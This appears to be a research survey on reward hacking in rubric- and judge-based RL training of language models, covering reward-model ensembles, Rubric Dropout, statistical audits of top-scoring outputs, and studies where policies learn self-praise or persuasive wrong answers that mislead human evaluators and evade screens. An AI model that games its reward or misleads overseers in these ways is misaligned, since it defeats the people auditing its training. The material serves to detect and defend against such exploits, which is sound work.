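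Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and turned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one. In a best-of-*n* test on summaries, ensembles with separately pretrained members won 90% of comparisons against the starting model's outputs, ensembles with shared pretraining won 87.3%, and single reward models averaged 85.3%. Using the members' lowest score generally worked worse than using their average, in contrast to the results of Coste and colleagues.

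During reinforcement learning, the policies still exploited errors that all the reward models shared. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a chatbot were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the policy's answers when it was trained against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length under one reward and lost most of their detail under another that rewarded only factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully on text near their training examples but can all err in the same direction on text far from them. If so, a penalty on disagreement is weakest on the kind of text that training is most likely to lead the policy to produce.

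### Making extractors fail differently

Using models from different companies may not make the extractors different enough. In Kohli's main test, pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.05 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering also lowered it, to 1.94.

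Combining extractors that use different methods seems more promising. A pattern-matching rule fails on unfamiliar formats, a tagging model on text unlike its labelled examples, and a language model on text that steers its reasoning, so there is no particular reason to expect a trick that works on one to work on another. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how software environments respond, uses a rule-based verifier for part of the reward and a language-model judge for the rest. The judge's biases cannot affect the rule-based part, so that part serves as an anchor. If it were 30% of the reward, a wrong output that fooled only the judge would earn at most 0.7, compared with 1 for a correct output. But if none of the outputs sampled for a hard prompt were correct, the 0.7 would still bring a positive advantage.

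The stage at which a team combines extractors also matters, because a strict rule at one stage can make the whole pipeline more lenient. In the earlier example, a response contained 14 true claims and 6 false ones, and the extractor returned 13 of the true and 2 of the false. Suppose three extractors each return true and false claims at those rates, their omissions are independent, and the verifier is perfect.

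| Claims the pipeline keeps | True claims | False claims | Score (should be 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one extractor | 13 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Returned by all three | 11.2 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Returned by at least two | 13.8 | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| Returned by any of them | 14.0 | 4.2 | 0.77 |

Keeping only the claims that every extractor finds makes the score worse, because a false claim never gets verified if even one extractor misses it. A pipeline that scores the ratio of supported claims should therefore keep every claim that any extractor finds and apply a strict rule only to the verifiers' verdicts. It also has to merge duplicates, or the same true claim in three wordings will count three times.

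Three pipelines that use the same parser or search engine will share its failures. The correlation between the pipelines' final scores reveals these shared failures, which may not appear when the three extractors are tested separately.

### Rubric Dropout

A team can switch extractors from step to step instead of combining their verdicts at each step. For a linear score, this has the same average effect as using the mean of their verdicts, but no single extractor's errors are rewarded at every step. The team has to use the same extractor for every output in a group, or GRPO would compare scores from different extractors.

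In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea by removing a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's rubric criteria from the reward at each step. They always kept at least three criteria and scored all 16 outputs in the group on those that remained. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge used for the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy on separate benchmarks with complete rubrics. The stronger judge's score served as the reference.

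Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best reference score in medicine, 31.2%, at about step 240. That score then fell while the training judge's score rose to 72%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600 with and without 50% dropout.

| Policy and field | Reference score, without → with | Gap between judges, without → with |
|---|---|---|
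| 8B, medicine | 28.2 → 30.1 | 40.3 → 38.4 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 → 57.4 | 37.2 → 29.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 → 26.2 | 46.9 → 44.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 → 43.7 | 46.6 → 43.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 → 16.3 | 50.0 → 52.5 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 → 37.8 | 48.1 → 43.9 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score in any run and mostly slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the largest policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. In the medical runs, removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

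Rubrics often state one requirement in several ways, which weakens the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and removed each group as a block, which raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Nearly every configuration was trained only once, and the explanation is also uncertain. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout only rescales the advantages in expectation. It also adds noise, which is largest for outputs whose advantage depends on a single criterion. This noise may slow the spread of a trick that satisfies just one criterion. But one judge scored every criterion, so a trick that makes this judge lenient in general would still raise the reward at every step.

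### Which combinations have faced a policy

The table separates combinations that supplied a training reward from those that researchers tested only on fixed outputs.

| Combination | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five reward models, cautious rules | Training, Coste and colleagues | Needed only a small KL penalty |
| Five separately pretrained reward models | Training, Eisenstein and colleagues | Better outputs, but shared habits survived |
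| Rules, then a model for rejected answers | Training, Huang and colleagues | Success depended on the model |
| Language-model judge plus a style check | Training, Froger and colleagues | Stopped one exploit |
| Jury of language-model judges | Training, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* | Kept the judges' shared doubt |
| Random subsets of criteria, one judge | Training, Yang and colleagues | Slower decline in most runs |
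| Majority or weighted vote of nine judges | Fixed outputs, Kohli | Little or no gain over the best judge |

None of these experiments tests pooling claims from several extractors or switching between whole extractors at random. Both should help according to the arithmetic, but it leaves out errors that the extractors share, and a policy might find those.

### Cost and disagreement

Running three extractors on every output triples the compute used for extraction, but when acceptance must be unanimous, a single rejection makes further runs unnecessary. The pipeline can therefore start with the extractor that uses the least compute and pass on only the outputs it accepts. With the independent extractors from the first table, this takes an average of 1.09 extractor runs per output on the hard prompt and 2.13 on an easy prompt where 60% of outputs are good. Liu and colleagues suggest such cascades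 in their survey of reward models for systems that score large numbers of outputs. Rubric Dropout adds no judge calls.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that combining learned scorers also takes more memory, since there are several models to store. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as several output layers on one shared network, small trainable additions to a common base model, or averaging the parameters of several models into one. These designs usually start from the same pretrained model, so part of the saving comes from giving up the differences between models that helped most in the 2023 experiments.

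The extractors' disagreements are useful even if the reward ignores them. The majority of Kohli's nine judges was right on 90.9% of the items they all agreed on and on 63.1% of the others. The rate of disagreement can also reveal a change during training. When Coste and colleagues rewarded the plain average, the variance among their reward models grew to two to three times its initial value, which suggests that the policy was exploiting individual models. With noisy labels and a penalty on variance, the variance grew by only about 20%.

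Outputs on which the extractors disagree are good candidates for human review, but there may be too many to read. Three independent extractors with 5% error rates disagree on 14% of outputs, or about 70 of the 512 outputs in a typical training step. Reviewers also need to see some outputs that every extractor accepted, since a trick that works on all of them causes no disagreement.

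## Having people audit the highest-scoring outputs

If a trick fools every extractor and the reference scorer, someone has to read the outputs to find it. People can read only a tiny fraction of a run's outputs, so an audit's value depends mostly on which ones they read.

### Why the top scores come first

Suppose about 100 training steps have produced 50,000 outputs, and 50 of them (0.1%) exploit an extractor error. A random sample of 100 outputs has a 10% chance of including one. But the exploit raises the score, so 45 of the 50 might be among the 150 highest-scoring outputs, where they make up 30%. Ten outputs drawn at random from those 150 have about a 97% chance of including at least one. A random sample from all 50,000 would need about 3,600 outputs to have the same chance.

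An extractor's average error isn't enough to tell whether its errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer whose errors average zero at every level of true reward. True rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on outputs whose true reward is within one unit of the mean, and it scores all other outputs exactly. Outputs that score 3 then have an average true reward of 0.45, but those that score 6 average only 0.38, because nearly all of them are ordinary outputs with a large error. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the trained policy's quality depends on how accurate the reward is for high-quality outputs, rather than on the reward's average error.

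A sample without faults also gives an upper limit on the share of bad outputs, at a chosen confidence level. If a share *p* of a group is bad, the chance that *n* outputs from it are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Sixty clean outputs therefore show, with 95% confidence, that at most about 5% of the group is bad, and 300 clean outputs lower the limit to about 1%. The limit applies only to the group the sample came from.

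### Drawing the sample

The team first freezes a checkpoint and saves its recent outputs with their scores, extracted items and evidence. It then draws outputs from several lists, for example in these numbers:

| List | Outputs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 30 | Exploits that already earn full reward |
| Largest rise in score since the last audit, on the same prompt | 20 | Exploits that are spreading but haven't reached the top |
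| Largest disagreement between extractors | 20 | Errors that only some of the extractors make |
| Random | 60 | Common faults, including wrongly rejected outputs |

Before the auditors start, the team shuffles the outputs and hides each output's score and the list it came from. An auditor who knows that an output scored 1.0 may look for reasons to agree.

Comparing outputs with older ones can expose changes too gradual to notice otherwise. *CARE* (2026), a method for revising rubrics during training, defines reward hacking as producing an output that has a high rubric score but is much worse than an "anchor" output with a similar score. Auditors can apply this definition by pairing each top output with an older one that has the same score and judging which is better. If a given score still represents the same quality, they should prefer the older output about half the time, and there is only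 about a 5% chance that they would prefer it in 20 or more of 30 pairs.

### Tracing a fault to its stage

The auditor first judges the whole output against the evidence, without seeing the rubric or the extractor's list. An audit of the individual criteria alone would have passed the medical policy of Mahmoud and colleagues, which beat the original model only when judges used the rubrics. The auditor then marks each extracted item as faithful or distorted, adds any missing items, and checks the verdicts. The results usually point to a stage:

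| Finding | Probable source | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim in the output is missing from the list | Extractor | Add the output to the extractor's training and test sets |
| A claim in the list differs from the text | Extractor or normaliser | The same, or a change to the rules |
| The evidence is about something else | Search | Keep more context in the query |
| The evidence contradicts a claim that passed | Verifier | Retrain or replace it |
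| The output meets a criterion's wording but not its purpose | Flawed criterion | Rewrite the criterion |
| Every item is right, but the output is bad | Missing criterion or aggregator | Add a criterion or change the scoring rule |

The distinction between the two kinds of rubric fault comes from *CARE*, which rewrites a flawed criterion but adds a new one when the rubric doesn't cover a problem.

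### Setting the threshold beforehand

The team should decide what result would stop the run before anyone reads an output. Stopping an expensive run is unwelcome, and people can explain away almost any single fault. One possible rule is to continue if at most two of the 30 top outputs are bad, and to pause for repairs if three or more are. The chance of a pause then depends on how many of the top outputs are really bad:

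| Bad share of top outputs | Chance of finding three or more in 30 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 30% | 99.8% |

A team that wants to reliably detect when 10% of the highest-scoring outputs are faulty needs a larger sample or a stricter rule. It should also record whether the faults have the same cause, because three faults with a shared cause are more worrying than three unrelated ones.

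The choice between repairing the extractor to continue training and returning to an earlier checkpoint depends on how often the trick appears in the random sample. If it doesn't appear, it is probably still rare, and the policy can unlearn it after the repair. If most of the sampled outputs contain it, returning to an earlier checkpoint is safer, because many groups may no longer contain a better output to reinforce.

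### Estimating the overall error rate

Outputs from the top of the range can't be treated as typical. Suppose auditors read 30 of the 150 top outputs and find nine bad ones, then read 60 of the other 49,850 and find none. Nine bad outputs in 90 would suggest an error rate of 10%, a hundred times the true rate. To correct for this, the team weights each output by the inverse of its probability of selection:

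estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ bᵢ/πᵢ,

where *N* is the number of outputs in the pool, bᵢ is 1 if output *i* is bad and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the audit selects it. Each top output had a probability of 0.2 and so represents five outputs. The nine bad ones stand for 45, and the estimate is 45/50,000, or 0.09%.

That estimate is close to the truth, but one bad output among the other 60 would have represented 831 outputs and raised it to 1.75%. Even with no bad outputs among those 60, the error rate outside the top group could be as high as 5% by the rule of three. If an output could enter the audit through two independent draws, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, its inclusion probability πᵢ is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. Outputs picked by hand have no known inclusion probability, so the estimate has to leave them out.

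An audit of the top scores also misses correct outputs that the pipeline rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected, and 38.5% of them were correct. Reading ten of those rejections at random would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Rejected responses to hard prompts may be the best place to look. In another study they cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

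### When the scores tie

A pass-or-fail reward can't rank the outputs that pass. Ties can also be common with detailed rubrics. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that after 600 steps, one policy earned full rubric credit on all eight outputs in 41.2% of prompt groups.

Prompt difficulty can replace the score in choosing what to read. On the hard prompt from earlier sections, 34% of accepted outputs are bad, so ten of them include a bad one with a probability of 98%. On the easy prompt, where 0.7% are bad, the probability is 7%. The team can therefore start with accepted outputs on prompts that the untrained model rarely passed. (The current acceptance rate is a poor guide, because late in training it may be close to 100% everywhere.)

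Errors may also be concentrated in a few prompts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of the leaky coding tests discussed earlier. Sampling 16 programs per task was enough to predict where wrong code would earn a reward, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives.

### Outputs that persuade the auditor

Some exploits are obvious to any reader, such as the empty outputs that made up 88% of the false positives in one set of runs that Gupta and Joshi cite. Others are harder to see because a policy that learns to persuade an automatic judge may also become more persuasive to people.

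*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two seven-billion-parameter models. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model that imitates human judgements.) One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs and was rewarded for passing two simple tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes per answer and ten per program. The table gives the share of wrong outputs they accepted.

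| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. After training, their wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, and their wrong programs were harder to read. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs can be misled in the same way.

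Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training setup and described them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code had cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of the examples the policy couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it could reward an argument for being convincing but not for being correct. When they fixed both problems for the general reward model, switched to a newer policy model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they reintroduced the missing-text problems but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain in the other two settings.

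The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It is still relevant to audits because the evaluators accepted many more wrong outputs after training, and some extraction pipelines also have judges that can't see the evidence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a policy trained against a judge without a reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

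An audit is less informative when auditors miss faults. If 30% of the top outputs are bad, auditors who recognize every bad output have a 97% chance of catching at least one in a sample of ten. That chance falls to 86% if they accept 41.0% of the bad outputs, and to 67% if they accept 65.1%. At the 65.1% rate, finding no faults in 60 outputs shows only that at most about 14% are bad.

More time and better evidence should help auditors. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which hardly anyone can read in three minutes. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people evaluating language models, found that they often skimmed or matched keywords, and that well-written answers led them to fill gaps and excuse contradictions. Auditors should check claims one by one, with the relevant passage for each. The team can also mix in outputs with known faults. If the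 auditors find 14 of 20, they miss about 30%, and the team can divide the observed share of bad outputs by 0.7 to estimate the true share. This correction will be too small if faults produced by training are harder to spot than the planted ones.

Reading the sample of 130 outputs carefully, at ten minutes each, takes about 22 hours. Wen and colleagues paid up to $9 for a ten-minute judgement. At $9 per output, one audit costs about $1,200 and 25 audits cost about $29,000. Having two people read every output doubles these costs.

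### A testbed with known exploits

To study how exploits begin, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL. One language-model judge gives a clean rubric score, a second checks for one chosen feature, and the reward is

clean score + 0.5 × [1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0].

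Qwen3-4B was trained on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, with four different features on each. The table gives the step at which exploitation began. The number in brackets is an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, calculated as the odds that a good output had the feature divided by the odds that a poor one did.

| Rewarded feature | Instruction following | Medical questions |
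|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
| Warm or reassuring tone | Not exploited | 68 (1.02) |
| Fixed format | 301 (0.86) | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |

In both fields, exploitation began earlier when the feature was more common in good outputs than in poor ones, probably because training on the clean score had already made such features more frequent. Early audits should therefore also count harmless-looking habits in good outputs. The pattern is based on six runs. The size of the bonus also matters, since raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of exploitation from step 133 to step 70 in the medical run with rewarded words.

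The self-praise exploit did the most damage. On a medical benchmark, the self-praising policy scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training on the clean score and 42.8 before training. Such damage might not show up on general benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy trained on instruction following scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained on the clean score.

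Five of the authors also judged whether the rewarded feature was absent, weak or dominant in 120 outputs, without knowing the scores or training steps. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 85.1% of the time, and all five agreed on 70.8% of the outputs. Only one output received both "absent" and "dominant" labels. But the annotators knew which feature to look for, so people searching for an unknown exploit would probably agree less.

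### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language model with tools could find the exploits. Their auditing agent received the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores, but not the clean scores or the bonus. It compared early and late outputs, looked for a suspicious feature, counted how often it occurred at different training steps, and narrowed down when it began to spread.

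The agent flagged all six exploited runs. The better of its two versions placed the start of the exploit within 16 steps of the reference in five runs and 82 steps too late in the sixth, where the rewarded format had spread gradually. It cost about five cents per run. Simpler monitors, which read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed three of the six runs, even when they had the scores.

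The evaluation didn't include the two runs without exploitation, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The agent also worked from complete logs after training, so it could compare early outputs with late ones, where the feature was everywhere. During a live run, the contrast would be weaker. Its diagnoses were also sometimes wrong. In the medical run with rewarded words, one version cited the correct phrase as evidence but described the problem as self-praise. A person should therefore confirm the cause before anyone changes the extractor.

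Wang and colleagues recommend the same search to human auditors, who might otherwise read only the latest top outputs. After spotting a suspicious feature, auditors should count how often it appears at widely spaced checkpoints, then closely read outputs from around the point where the count rises. In an exploratory trial, an agent that mainly compared the first and last outputs dated the start of an exploit to step 631, although it had begun around step 116.

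### Machine screening before human review

A screening program can check every output and send the suspicious ones to auditors. Suppose it catches 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If it checks all 50,000 outputs in the first example, it flags about 1,040, of which 40 are bad, so auditors would mostly read good outputs. It flags 38 of the 150 top outputs, and 36 of those are bad. Screening therefore works best after the team has narrowed the pool.

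The screen missed nine bad outputs among the top 150, and these may be the most important ones, since they could share a trick that works on both the extractor and the screen. Auditors should therefore also read some of the 112 unflagged outputs. A random sample of ten would have about a 57% chance of including at least one of the nine.

One simple screen measures the share of criteria that the training judge credits but a stronger judge rejects. Yang and colleagues track this share during training and call it the overclaim fraction, though they caution that the stronger judge isn't ground truth. *OPD Before RL* uses a narrower screen for outputs that contain claims of their own correctness. A keyword search flags these outputs, though it misses any phrasing that isn't on its list. A language model then regrades the flagged outputs, quoting supporting text for each criterion.

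Detecting unfamiliar exploits is harder. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a language model looked for artificial exploits by coding agents. Its average F1 across categories rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten outputs, but F1 stayed between 0 and 0.4 for exploits that depended on meaning rather than form. Screening by a language model can therefore save auditors time on exploits with visible patterns, but it can't yet replace them for text that is subtly wrong.

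### What laboratories have reported

AI companies seem to have published few details of these audits, such as how many outputs people read or what result would stop a run. One of the clearer accounts is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. No evaluation collapsed or training metric jumped. One such metaphor was harmless, so someone reading one answer at a time would have had little reason to report it. The pattern became obvious only across several generations of models, and OpenAI attributes it to small incentives in training. Counting these metaphors at successive checkpoints might have exposed the pattern sooner.

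Questioning a finished model can also fail to reveal what it learned to exploit. Anthropic describes a test model that researchers trained to exploit biases in reward models. It withstood black-box red-teaming, in which testers can only send prompts and read the replies. A team auditing its own training run has more information, because it can look up which outputs earned the highest rewards.
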